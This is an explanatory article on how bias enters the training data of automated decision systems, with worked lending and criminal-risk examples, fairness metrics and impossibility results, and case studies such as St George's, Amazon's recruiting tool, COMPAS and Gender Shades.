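# Bias in the training data of automated decision systems, and why unbiased datasets are hard to build

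## How a decision system learns from past cases, and where bias enters

A decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person, such as whether to interview a job applicant, treat a patient, approve a loan or investigate a benefit claim. Many of these systems use machine learning, which means they apply patterns that a program extracted from records of past cases, called training data, rather than rules that a person wrote. Lenders and employers were early users. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists pretrial detention, child-protection screening and welfare eligibility among the decisions for which governments have adopted such systems.

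Automated decision systems can improve on human decisions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness in machine learning, cite a 2002 study in which automated underwriting of loans was more accurate and less racially unequal than manual underwriting. But a system that learns from records also learns their flaws. A group may hardly appear in the records, or its recorded outcomes may reflect how officials treated its members more than what those members did.

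### A loan screener, step by step

A bank that wants software to screen applications for small personal loans might start with its files on several thousand loans from the past decade. To turn these files into training data, its developers first choose the features, which are the recorded facts about a case that the model will use as input. In this example, they are income, existing debts, length of credit history, occupation and postcode. The developers then choose the label, which is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. Here the label is 1 if the borrower repaid on time and 0 otherwise.

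That choice already involves some judgement. The bank cares about creditworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, and a borrower who paid two weeks late gets the same 0 as one who never repaid the loan. A label that stands in for the quantity someone actually wants to measure is called a proxy label.

The next step is training. Suppose 100 past borrowers had a steady income, small debts and six years of credit history, and 92 of them repaid. The natural score for the next applicant with the same facts is 0.92. The textbook's chapter *Classification* describes the ideal score as a lookup table of such frequencies, with one for every combination of features. With thirty features, though, most combinations occur once or never, so the learning algorithm fits a formula with adjustable weights. It changes the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible over all the training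 cases. The algorithm uses any regularity that improves the match, whether it comes from the borrowers' thrift or from the bank's past habits. The developers keep some files out of training and use them to test the model.

The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the bank needs a threshold to turn it into a decision. If the bank earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €4,000 on a default, an applicant who repays with probability p brings in 1,000p − 4,000(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.8, so an applicant with a score of 0.83 gets the loan and one with 0.79 does not. A bank with different costs would set a different threshold for the same model.

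### What "bias" means

People who call such a screener biased may mean different things. To a statistician, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. A screener that scores everybody five points too low is biased in this sense, even if no group suffers more than another. In law and public debate, the word usually means an unfair disadvantage to a group. It can also mean a mismatch between a dataset and what it should describe. For example, the bank's files cover people it has lent to, but the screener will judge everyone who applies. Mitchell and colleagues note that records of past repayment often cover only formal banks, and so understate the reliability of immigrant communities that historically borrowed and repaid informally.

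Discriminatory bias does not seem to require statistical bias, though this is disputed. Mitchell and colleagues ask what would follow if we could measure crime perfectly. The data would contain no statistical error, but they would still record a society that produces and defines crime unequally, and a policy built on them could still be unjust. Given this example, the claim in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) that all discriminatory bias is necessarily also statistical bias seems too strong.

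From here on, biased data means data with a gap between the records and what they ought to describe. Such a gap can put a group at an unfair disadvantage, but it does not always do so. If the bank has lost one branch's files, and that branch's customers resemble everyone else's, the model is barely affected. Accurate records of an unequal world are harder to classify, because whether they contain a gap depends on whether the bank wants to describe how people fared or how they would have fared under fair treatment.

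### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. For US lenders, these include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age (*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, 2025). In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject "fairness through unawareness", the practice of withholding these attributes from a model to prevent bias, because they can usually be predicted from other features.

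Suppose a town has 100 past borrowers from group A, of whom 90 repaid, and 100 from group B, of whom 70 repaid. A model given only group membership scores every A at 0.90 and every B at 0.70, so a threshold of 0.8 admits all of A and none of B. The bank then removes group membership from the data and keeps the postcode. Ninety of the As and ten of the Bs live in the north of town, and the rest live in the south. If repayment within each group does not depend on address, 88 of the 100 northerners repaid (81 As and 7 Bs), as did 72 of the 100 southerners (9 As and 63 Bs). The model therefore scores the north at 0.88 and the south at 0.72, and the same threshold admits 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Removing group membership changes the decision for 20 of the 200 people.

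Real datasets seldom contain one feature as telling as this postcode, but a model can combine many weak hints. To measure how much the other features reveal, researchers train a second model to predict the protected attribute from them and report its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, obtained 0.93 for sex in Adult, a widely used income dataset, and 0.79 for age in a German credit dataset. Such leakage makes unequal decisions possible but does not guarantee them. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, reached at most 0.65 for sex in 30,000 Taiwanese credit records, and their lending models passed all the standard fairness measures. They still treat the 0.65 as proof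 of hidden discrimination, though it is a modest signal.

Sometimes the features that reveal a removed attribute are the product of earlier decisions. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) examines US consumer loans from 2007 to 2018 and removes income from the features. Much of the gap between income groups returned through the interest rate, which reflected an earlier human judgement of the borrower, and a smaller part returned through loan size and home ownership. Income is not on the list of protected attributes, and the data did not record race or sex, so this is evidence only of how a removed attribute can still have an effect through other features.

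If the bank also deleted the features that reveal group membership, it would lose useful information. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives the example of the length of an applicant's credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals the applicant's age. Removing inputs also does not reliably help the disadvantaged group. *Big Data and Discrimination* reports that, in a simulation on real mortgage data, restricting the inputs can have little effect on disparity and can even widen the gaps in the prices borrowers pay.

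### Counting errors in two groups

The list of features is therefore not enough to show whether a screener treats groups evenly, so one has to count its decisions. Suppose the bank lends to all of the next 1,500 applicants, whatever their scores, and waits to see who repays. This test is expensive, but if the bank lent only to applicants above the threshold, it would never learn what the others would have done. Sorting applicants by what the model predicted and what then happened gives a confusion matrix. Here a "positive" is a repaid loan, and the model selects applicants who score above the threshold.

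| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, repaid: true positives (TP) | 640 | 210 |
| Selected, defaulted: false positives (FP) | 60 | 30 |
| Not selected, would have been a good loan: false negatives (FN) | 160 | 140 |
| Not selected, defaulted: true negatives (TN) | 140 | 120 |

The base rate, the share of a group with a positive label, is 80% in group A and 70% in group B. Five common comparisons can be calculated from the same eight numbers.

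| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected (equal under statistical parity) | (TP + FP) / everyone | 70% | 48% |
| True positive rate (equal under equal opportunity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 30% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 8.6% | 12.5% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 6% | 6% |

Among people who would repay, the model turns away 40% in group B and 20% in group A. A bank that looked only at the last row, where the groups are equal, would miss this gap. Hardt and colleagues addressed this kind of gap when they proposed equal opportunity, which requires that people who pay back their loans have the same chance of getting one in either group. They preferred it to statistical parity because a lender can select equal shares of both groups by choosing carefully in one and at random in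 the other. When base rates differ, as they do here, a model cannot in general equalise all of these measures at once.

A false positive in lending benefits the borrower, but in fraud detection it puts an innocent person under suspicion. Amsterdam developed a model to select welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 features, none of them a protected attribute, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The Lighthouse Reports investigation *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the error rates of the first version. The model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among applicants who did not merit investigation, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. The false positive share, meaning wrongly flagged applicants as a percentage of the whole group, was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for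 Dutch ones. But the false discovery rate, the percentage of flags that were wrong, was lower for non-Dutch applicants (33%) than for Dutch ones (40%). The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

All of these measures except the share selected rely on the labels being correct, so a good result on them is only as informative as the labels. If caseworkers had labelled some blameless applicants as deserving investigation, flagging those applicants would count as a success.

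### Sources of harm, and when more data helps

The cause of a gap in a model's results between groups cannot be identified from the gap alone. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with two hypothetical cases. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks, and it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records contain too few women with heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. Her colleague, who is hiring laboratory technicians, trains a model on résumés and the ratings that people gave the candidates, and it rates far fewer women than men as suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but the gap remains.

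The two cases differ in their labels. The hospital's model lacked examples, but its labels recorded heart attacks. The hiring labels recorded what raters thought of candidates, and every new résumé was rated the same way. If raters take a point off when the candidate is a woman, ten thousand more résumés only help the model estimate that deduction more precisely.

Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm by the stage at which they arise. They call each one a "bias", which is a wider use of the word than the one adopted above. These lie in the data:

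- Historical bias: the records are accurate, but the world they describe leads the model to harmful results.
- Representation bias: some part of the population has too few cases for the model to work well on it.
- Measurement bias: a feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing of interest, or a worse one for some groups than for others. Label bias is the part of this that concerns labels.

The others arise in modelling or use:

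- Aggregation bias: developers fit one model to groups for whom the same facts mean different things.
- Learning bias: a choice made in training, such as a preference for a very compact model, widens the differences in performance.
- Evaluation bias: developers test the model on data that do not resemble the people it will judge.
- Deployment bias: people use the system for something other than its purpose, as when judges use a score for the risk of reoffending to set the length of a sentence.

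The scheme can be used to predict which remedies will fail, though its categories overlap and it deliberately includes no checklist of remedies. Collecting more records changes which people are in the dataset but not how they are turned into features and labels, so it can cure representation bias but will probably do little about measurement bias.

Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged the training data in several standard datasets, then tested the resulting models on undamaged cases. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data barely changed the gap in true positive rates. False labels did far more harm. In the Adult data, relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners widened the gap between men and women from 8 percentage points to 21, and relabelling all of them widened it to 55. In six of eight comparisons with a fifth of the positive labels wrong,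 leaving the disadvantaged group out of training altogether gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of those six differences were within the noise, so the experiment is better evidence that more data may not help than that it does harm.

None of these models received the protected attribute as a feature. The false labels did the most damage where the other features predicted group membership almost perfectly. In the two datasets where those features predicted it least well, even relabelling every positive case in the disadvantaged group did not significantly change the gap. The models could not easily tell the groups apart, so the error spread to both.

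## Accurate records of an unequal world

Historical bias occurs when accurate records of an unequal world lead a model to harmful results. It is hard to spot because nothing in the records is wrong. Suresh and Guttag give the example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, computed from large collections of text. In such embeddings, "nurse" is close to words for women and "engineer" is close to words for men, and embeddings computed from one decade's text reproduce that decade's stereotypes. These associations accurately reflect how the texts used the words.

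The definition fits decision systems less well because their labels often record what an official or manager decided. Such a label can record the decision accurately and still describe the person poorly.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, helped choose which applicants to interview. The work was slow, so he studied how he and his colleagues made their choices, then wrote a program to do the same. He also hoped it would be more consistent than they were. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected three-quarters of its applicants without an interview and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so most of the selection happened at this first stage.

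Franglen did by hand roughly what a learning algorithm does. He used the staff's choices as labels and adjusted the program's rules until, in 1979, its decisions matched the selection panel's 90–95% of the time. By 1982 it did all the initial screening. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name alone could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by three points on average.

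Several people noticed these rules before anyone acted on them. Franglen assured an internal review that they came from past admissions and would hardly matter. Collier, the lecturer who eventually exposed the program, writes in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) that a junior administrator, William Evans, raised concerns in 1984 and that a manager told him to keep them confidential. Collier found out by chance in November 1986, when he passed an office where Evans was entering applications. He asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. When the same applicant was entered as a non-white woman, the score was 37. Higher scores were worse, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point difference is the sum of the two penalties, 15 and 3.

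Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which published its findings in February 1988. The school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a minister's answer to Parliament recorded in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). Up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. The editorial stressed that the program only reproduced the staff's bias and added none of its own. This is plausible, given how Franglen wrote the rules, but the agreement rate does not prove it, because even 95% agreement leaves 100 of 2,000 applications on which the program and the panel differed, more than the 60 interviews in question.

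The school's admissions figures would not have revealed that the program discriminated. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. According to the editorial, such percentages mean little without the share of applicants who had such names, and nobody collected that figure. The Commission could prove discrimination because the program contained explicit rules that anyone could read.

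### Amazon's recruiting tool

The evidence about Amazon is thinner and comes mainly from a Reuters report by Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which relies on five unnamed people who knew the project. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh built programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

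The models tracked some 50,000 terms from those résumés. They learned to give little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as coding, and to favour verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They also marked down graduates of two women's colleges and any résumé with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

By 2015 Amazon's specialists had noticed that the tool's ratings for technical posts were not gender-neutral. They edited the programs to ignore these terms, but could not be sure that the models would not find other signs of sex. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had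 looked at its recommendations.

Dastin's report traces the problem to the shortage of women among past applicants, but that shortage alone may not explain it. Lumley (2018), a statistician, points out that such a model ought to estimate an applicant's probability of acceptance, which depends on human prejudice but not on how many men and women applied. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women applied, and managers hired 90 of the men. If they also hired 10 of the women, the word "women's" would not change the predicted chance of being hired. If they hired only 5, it would halve that chance.

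This reasoning assumes that the label was "hired" or "rejected", but Dastin did not report what the label was. The developers may have used only the résumés of people Amazon had hired, and scored new applicants by how closely their résumés resembled those. In that case, if 90 of 100 hires were men, the word "women's" would look unusual even if every manager had been fair. The published facts do not seem sufficient to classify Amazon's tool, although it is often cited as a clear example of historical bias.

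### What "free of bias" could mean

St George's is easier to classify in one sense, because we know what the labels were. As a record of the panel's decisions, the files were accurate. As a record of who would have made a good doctor, they were not, and the problem is then label bias, with the panel's choice as a poor proxy label for merit. Two people could agree on everything in the files and still disagree about whether they were biased. The reasoning behind this can be set out in four steps:

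1. To call a dataset biased is to say that it departs from some standard.
2. At least three standards are available. One is the population as it is, so that the dataset contains the right mix of people. Another is the quantity as it truly is, so that every label is correct. The last is the world as it ought to be, so that the dataset shows what would have happened under fair treatment.
3. These standards can disagree.
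4. Where they disagree, no dataset satisfies all of them.

In the town described earlier, 90 of 100 borrowers in group A repaid their loans, as did 70 of 100 in group B. Suppose these records are accurate, but local employers laid off group B workers first whenever business was slow, and 90 of the 100 group B borrowers would have repaid if employers had treated everyone equally. The bank's data would then represent the town's borrowers and have correct labels, but it would not show the world as it ought to be.

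The bank could raise group B's repayment rate to about 90% in two ways, but each fails one of the standards. It could relabel 20 of the group's 30 defaulters as good borrowers, which would make those 20 labels false. Or it could leave every label alone and delete 22 of the defaulters, which would leave 70 repaid loans out of 78, but the file would no longer represent the town.

The conclusion would not hold if employers had treated everyone alike, because one file could then have met all three standards. It also does not apply to errors that no one would defend, such as a repaid loan that a clerk entered as a default.

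Institutions already edit accurate records on moral grounds. Mitchell and colleagues mention that US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and that the designers of a pretrial risk tool stopped counting missed court dates after a set period. Few people would call these records biased because they are deliberately incomplete. One could still argue that a dataset should simply be true, and that whoever makes the decision can correct for injustice afterwards. This argument has some merit, because no one has records of the world as it ought to be, and describing that world takes a moral theory. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) observes that Mitchell and colleagues write of the world "as it should and could be" but never define it.

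Whether reproducing prejudice is a defect depends on what the model is for. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a model has to reproduce a bank's prejudices to forecast the bank's decisions well. The same prejudices are a defect if the model will replace the bank's judgement. The St George's program would have looked excellent if it had been measured against the panel's choices.

### Constructs and observations

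*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the construct space, which contains the characteristics on which we would ideally base a decision, from the observed space, which contains what we can measure. A college may want students with grit, for example, but it can only get their scores on a survey about grit. In these terms, the disagreement is about the construct space, which nobody can observe. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction for labels, with creditworthiness as the construct and loan default as its observed stand-in.

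Since nobody can inspect the construct space, a designer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get": the observations closely reflect the constructs, so a difference between two people's records is a real difference between the people.
- "We're all equal": the groups are nearly the same in the construct space, so a difference between their records comes from somewhere else. This can be a factual belief. It can also be a moral position, on which the groups do differ, but for reasons outside people's control that the decision ought to ignore.

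The choice of assumption determines which systems are acceptable. Friedler and colleagues define fairness as giving similar decisions to people who are close in the construct space. If what you see is what you get, a system achieves this by treating similar records similarly, and equalising results between groups would be unfair. If we are all equal, a system avoids discrimination by giving the groups equal results, because treating similar records similarly would pass on any distortion in the records. A college that trusts its entrance exams can reasonably take the first approach. A college has a reason to take the second if it thinks the exam questions favour a particular culture, or if it wants admissions to even out class differences.

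Both assumptions may be false. Friedler and colleagues cite research that the verbal questions in the SAT, a US college entrance test, work differently for African-American students. This is evidence against taking the scores at face value, but it does not show that the groups are equal in what the college wants to select for. The groups may differ a little, and the test may exaggerate the difference. In that case, requiring equal results would disadvantage the group that is ahead, while trusting the scores would disadvantage the other group.

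### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Even people who accept the labels as they stand can disagree about whether a model is fair. This happened in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both claims can be true. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When these rates differ, ratings that are equally reliable for both groups must have different error rates.

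The reason is arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of true positives is TP = TPR × pN, where TPR is the true positive rate, and the number of false positives is FP = FPR × (1 − p)N, where FPR is the false positive rate. The false discovery rate, FDR, is FP/(TP + FP), so FDR/(1 − FDR) equals FP/TP. Substituting the first two expressions and solving for FPR gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

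This holds for any yes-or-no decision, whether a program or a judge makes it. If two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates will differ because of the factor p/(1 − p), where p is a group's base rate.

Suppose two groups of 100 defendants, C and D, have base rates of reoffending of 50% and 20%. In both groups, a model flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who will not.

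| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Will reoffend and flagged (TP) | 40 | 16 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Will not reoffend but flagged (FP) | 10 | 16 |
| False discovery rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |

A flag is wrong 20% of the time in group C and 50% of the time in group D, only because more people in group D do not reoffend. To lower group D's false discovery rate to 20% while still catching 16 reoffenders, the model may wrongly flag only 4 of the 80 people who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is then 5% in group D and 20% in group C. Chouldechova works out how such a gap affects sentences. If every flagged defendant serves an extra twelve months, people in group C who would not have reoffended serve on average 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 months more than those in group D.

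The developers could instead hold the false discovery rate at 20% and the false positive rate at 5% in both groups. The model would then catch only 20% of the reoffenders in group C, against 80% in group D, as follows from the identity. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the false discovery rates differ. The arithmetic doesn't determine which measure to equalise, and Amsterdam chose a different one, the false positive share.

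*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. It imposes three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out positive. The average score of people who turn out positive must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who turn out negative.

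We can call these averages y and x. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to its number of positives, so 50x + 50y = 50 for group C and 80x + 20y = 20 for group D. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions.

### What the theorem excludes

Under the theorem, the measures cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Yes-or-no flags allow one more exception, a model that never flags anyone wrongly. Its false positive and false discovery rates are zero in both groups, and it can miss the same share of positives in each. Such a model would usually have to be very cautious about flagging anyone.

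Narrowing one gap does not always widen another. Suppose an earlier version of the model correctly flagged only 12 of the 20 reoffenders in group D and wrongly flagged the same 16 people. Its true positive rate there was 60%, against 80% in group C, and its false discovery rate was 16/28, or 57%, against 20%. If the developers find better features and the model now correctly flags 16 of the reoffenders, the gap in true positive rates closes, the gap in false discovery rates shrinks from 37 points to 30, and no other measure in the identity gets worse.

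The theorem also does little to rule out small differences, at least when base rates are fairly close. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed the measures to differ by up to five percentage points. They counted the combinations of error rates that were arithmetically possible, and found many when base rates differed by less than 20 points. Suppose group D had 100 people and a base rate of 40%, and the model caught 32 of the 40 reoffenders and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 60 people. Its true positive rate would be the same as group C's, its false positive rate about 3 points lower and its false discovery rate about 4 points higher, which many people would accept.

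Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the measures can be nearly equal only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The two results are consistent, because base rates that differ by 10 points can count as "nearly equal" when the tolerance is 5.

The more optimistic paper's results have limits. A combination of error rates that is mathematically possible may still be unachievable for any model using the available features. In their tests on five real datasets, Bell and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they searched for suitable sets of people, so the tests show that such sets exist but not that a model could find them in advance. Bell and colleagues also show that splitting the groups further, for instance by both sex and race, either maintains or increases the largest difference in base rates, and so tends to leave fewer options.

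### When the base rates are in doubt

All of this assumes that the base rates are correct, and they may not be. COMPAS was tested against recorded reoffending, which depends on the police catching people. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, the recorded base rates will differ even if the true rates are equal.

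Suppose that 50 people in group D reoffended, just as in group C, but the police caught only 20 of them. Then 30 of the 80 people recorded as not reoffending did reoffend. Any number of the 16 flags that looked wrong, out of 32 in total, may have been right, so the actual false discovery rate in group D could be anything from 0% to 50%. The true positive rate, which is 80% in the records, would be between 32% and 64%, because the model flagged between 16 and 32 of the 50 reoffenders. With equal base rates, the theorem would no longer rule out equal measures, but this model would flag fewer reoffenders in group D than in group C.

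This objection does not undermine the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues state that their result assumes nothing about how the labels arose, so it applies to the recorded labels whether or not they are correct. The objection does put in doubt whether the recorded conflict is worth worrying about, and the data alone cannot settle that. The file would look the same if 20 people in group D reoffended and the police caught them all, or if 50 reoffended and the police caught 20. The FBI's clearance rates do not separate these cases either, because they show how many crimes go unsolved but not which group the uncaught offenders belong to. Someone who assumes that the groups reoffend at the same rate will attribute the gap to policing, while someone who trusts the records will attribute it to a difference in behaviour. Deciding between these readings would require evidence from outside the file,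 such as a survey that asks people about offences whether or not the police recorded them.

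## Groups with too few cases in the data

A dataset can also mislead because it has too few cases from some group, a problem called representation bias. Sometimes this happens because of how the data was collected. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a survey of teenage drug use that covers only high-school students, so it misses dropouts and teenagers who study at home. In other cases the group is simply small. If 5% of the adults in a population are pregnant, even a perfect random sample of 1,000 adults will include only about 50 pregnant people.

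### Why a small group loses out

A learning algorithm usually picks the model with the lowest average error over all the training cases, so a group of 900 counts nine times as much as a group of 100. Suppose a hospital has records of 900 men and 100 women, and wants a model that predicts a disease when a blood test result is above a cut-off. A cut-off of 50 gives the wrong answer for 5% of the men and 25% of the women, while a cut-off of 40 is wrong for 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The first makes 45 + 25 = 70 errors and the second makes 135 + 5 = 140, so the algorithm picks 50, which is more accurate for the men. With the same 900 men, it would pick 40 only if the data had more than 450 women.

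With 500 men and 500 women, the lower cut-off produces 100 errors, compared with 150 for the higher one. It reduces the women's error rate from 25% to 5% but raises the men's from 5% to 15%. A model that also had each patient's sex as an input could apply the higher cut-off to men and the lower one to women. But it would have to estimate the women's cut-off from 100 cases, perhaps ten of them with the disease, so a few unusual patients could shift that cut-off a long way.

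Neither problem arises if the same cut-off suits everybody, because the model can then learn the cut-off for women from the men's records. This may be why Ceccon and colleagues could remove 80% of the disadvantaged group from their training data with hardly any effect on the gap in true positive rates.

Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment showing where missing cases matter. Models learned from sample points to tell whether a spot in a picture belonged to a cat or the background. When the researchers removed the points around one ear, the models missed 54% of the cat's points there, compared with under 5% in the whole picture. When they removed a patch far from the cat's outline, the models did almost as well there as elsewhere.

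### Representation rate and coverage

There are two usual measures of how well a dataset represents a group. The representation rate is the group's number of cases divided by that of the largest group. Coverage is the group's number of cases, which developers compare with a minimum they have set. Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025), in *Explanatory Debiasing*, illustrate both with 900 patients and a minimum of 200:

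| Severity of condition | Patients | Representation rate | At least 200 cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 500/500 = 1.0 | Yes |
| Moderate | 150 | 150/500 = 0.3 | No |
| Severe | 250 | 250/500 = 0.5 | Yes |

A group can meet one measure and fail the other. If the hospital doubles its data from the same source, the moderate group grows to 300 patients and passes the minimum, but its representation rate is still 0.3. A dataset with five patients of each severity would give every group a rate of 1.0 but give a model very little to learn from. Shahbazi and colleagues consider the representation rate the stronger guarantee, though it is harder to satisfy. When one group is much smaller than another in the population, no dataset can both match the population's proportions and give every group a high rate.

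Developers have to decide for themselves the minimum number of cases needed to cover a group. A common rule of thumb, borrowed from statistics, is about 30, or between 20 and 50 for a minor subgroup. Thirty cases may be enough to estimate an average, but fitting a model with thirty features means estimating far more, so the rule is probably better treated as a bare minimum than as a number to aim for.

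### When attributes are combined

A dataset can have enough cases for each value of an attribute but too few for some combinations of values. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) examined ProPublica's COMPAS data on 6,889 people, using sex, four age bands, four racial groups and seven marital statuses. Each value on its own, such as "widowed" or "Hispanic", met a minimum of 10 cases. But the attributes have 2 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 224 possible combinations, so each combination would have only about 31 cases even if the data were spread evenly.

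The data had 65 combinations of attributes with fewer than 10 cases each, and 19 of these involved only two attributes. The count leaves out any combination that falls within a broader one already counted, so the full number is higher. Only two people in the data were widowed and Hispanic, and both had reoffended several times. A model that relied on those two cases would predict that every widowed Hispanic defendant will reoffend.

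Asudeh and colleagues tested how such gaps affect predictions by training a model on the four attributes without any of the 100 Hispanic women in the data. Its predictions were correct for 76% of people overall but for fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women kept for testing, which is worse than a coin toss. Accuracy for the group rose as they returned the other 80 women to the training data, 20 at a time, but the gains slowed after about 40. With only 20 women in the test, each woman's result changes the group's accuracy by five percentage points, so the experiment cannot locate a threshold precisely.

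Asudeh and colleagues repeated the test with two other groups. When the training data included no one from the group being tested, the model was right for 59% of men of "other races" and 39% of women of "other races". The number of training cases cannot explain this difference, since neither group had any. They attribute it to the men being more similar to the people who remained in the data.

### Gender Shades and later tests of face analysis

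*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of groups defined by more than one trait, examined software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It found that existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government set, they were 4.4% of the people, while lighter-skinned men were 59.4%. A system could therefore fail on most darker-skinned women and still get a good overall score.

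Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the study then divided into lighter and darker halves. Three commercial systems, in the versions available in spring 2017, misclassified these shares of each group:

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
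|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The systems' overall error rates were between 6% and 12%, but darker women, who were 21% of the people in the test, accounted for at least 61% of each system's errors. Poor photographs do not seem to be the main reason. In the South African pictures, which had consistent lighting and poses, Microsoft's system misclassified 24% of darker women and nobody else, although only about 27 of those pictures showed lighter women.

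The study is often cited as proof that unrepresentative training data make systems less accurate for some groups, but the companies did not disclose their training data, so this cause is an inference. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the data could explain the results for Face++, but a general shortage of darker-skinned people would not, because the system was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men.

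These figures are out of date, and face analysis has improved a great deal. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, from May 2026, reports that average errors and gaps between groups are falling among the newest programs that estimate age. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) also describes broad and lasting gains in face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. Grother works at NIST, the US standards institute, which has tested such software for years.

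The gaps remain, however. Grother's slides report one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35 at a fixed threshold. The algorithm wrongly matched two different men about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana.

The training data are only one possible cause of such gaps. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, failures to match two pictures of the same person depend strongly on photo quality, which suffers, for example, when a camera underexposes dark skin. False matches between different people occur even with excellent pictures, mainly because the faces are alike. A shortage of similar faces in the training data can make these errors more common.

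Old software also stays in use. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the program British police use to search their national database of faces (NPL, 2025). It measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, this rate at one of the lower settings was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, so a comparison by ethnicity alone would have hidden most of the problem, as in Gender Shades.

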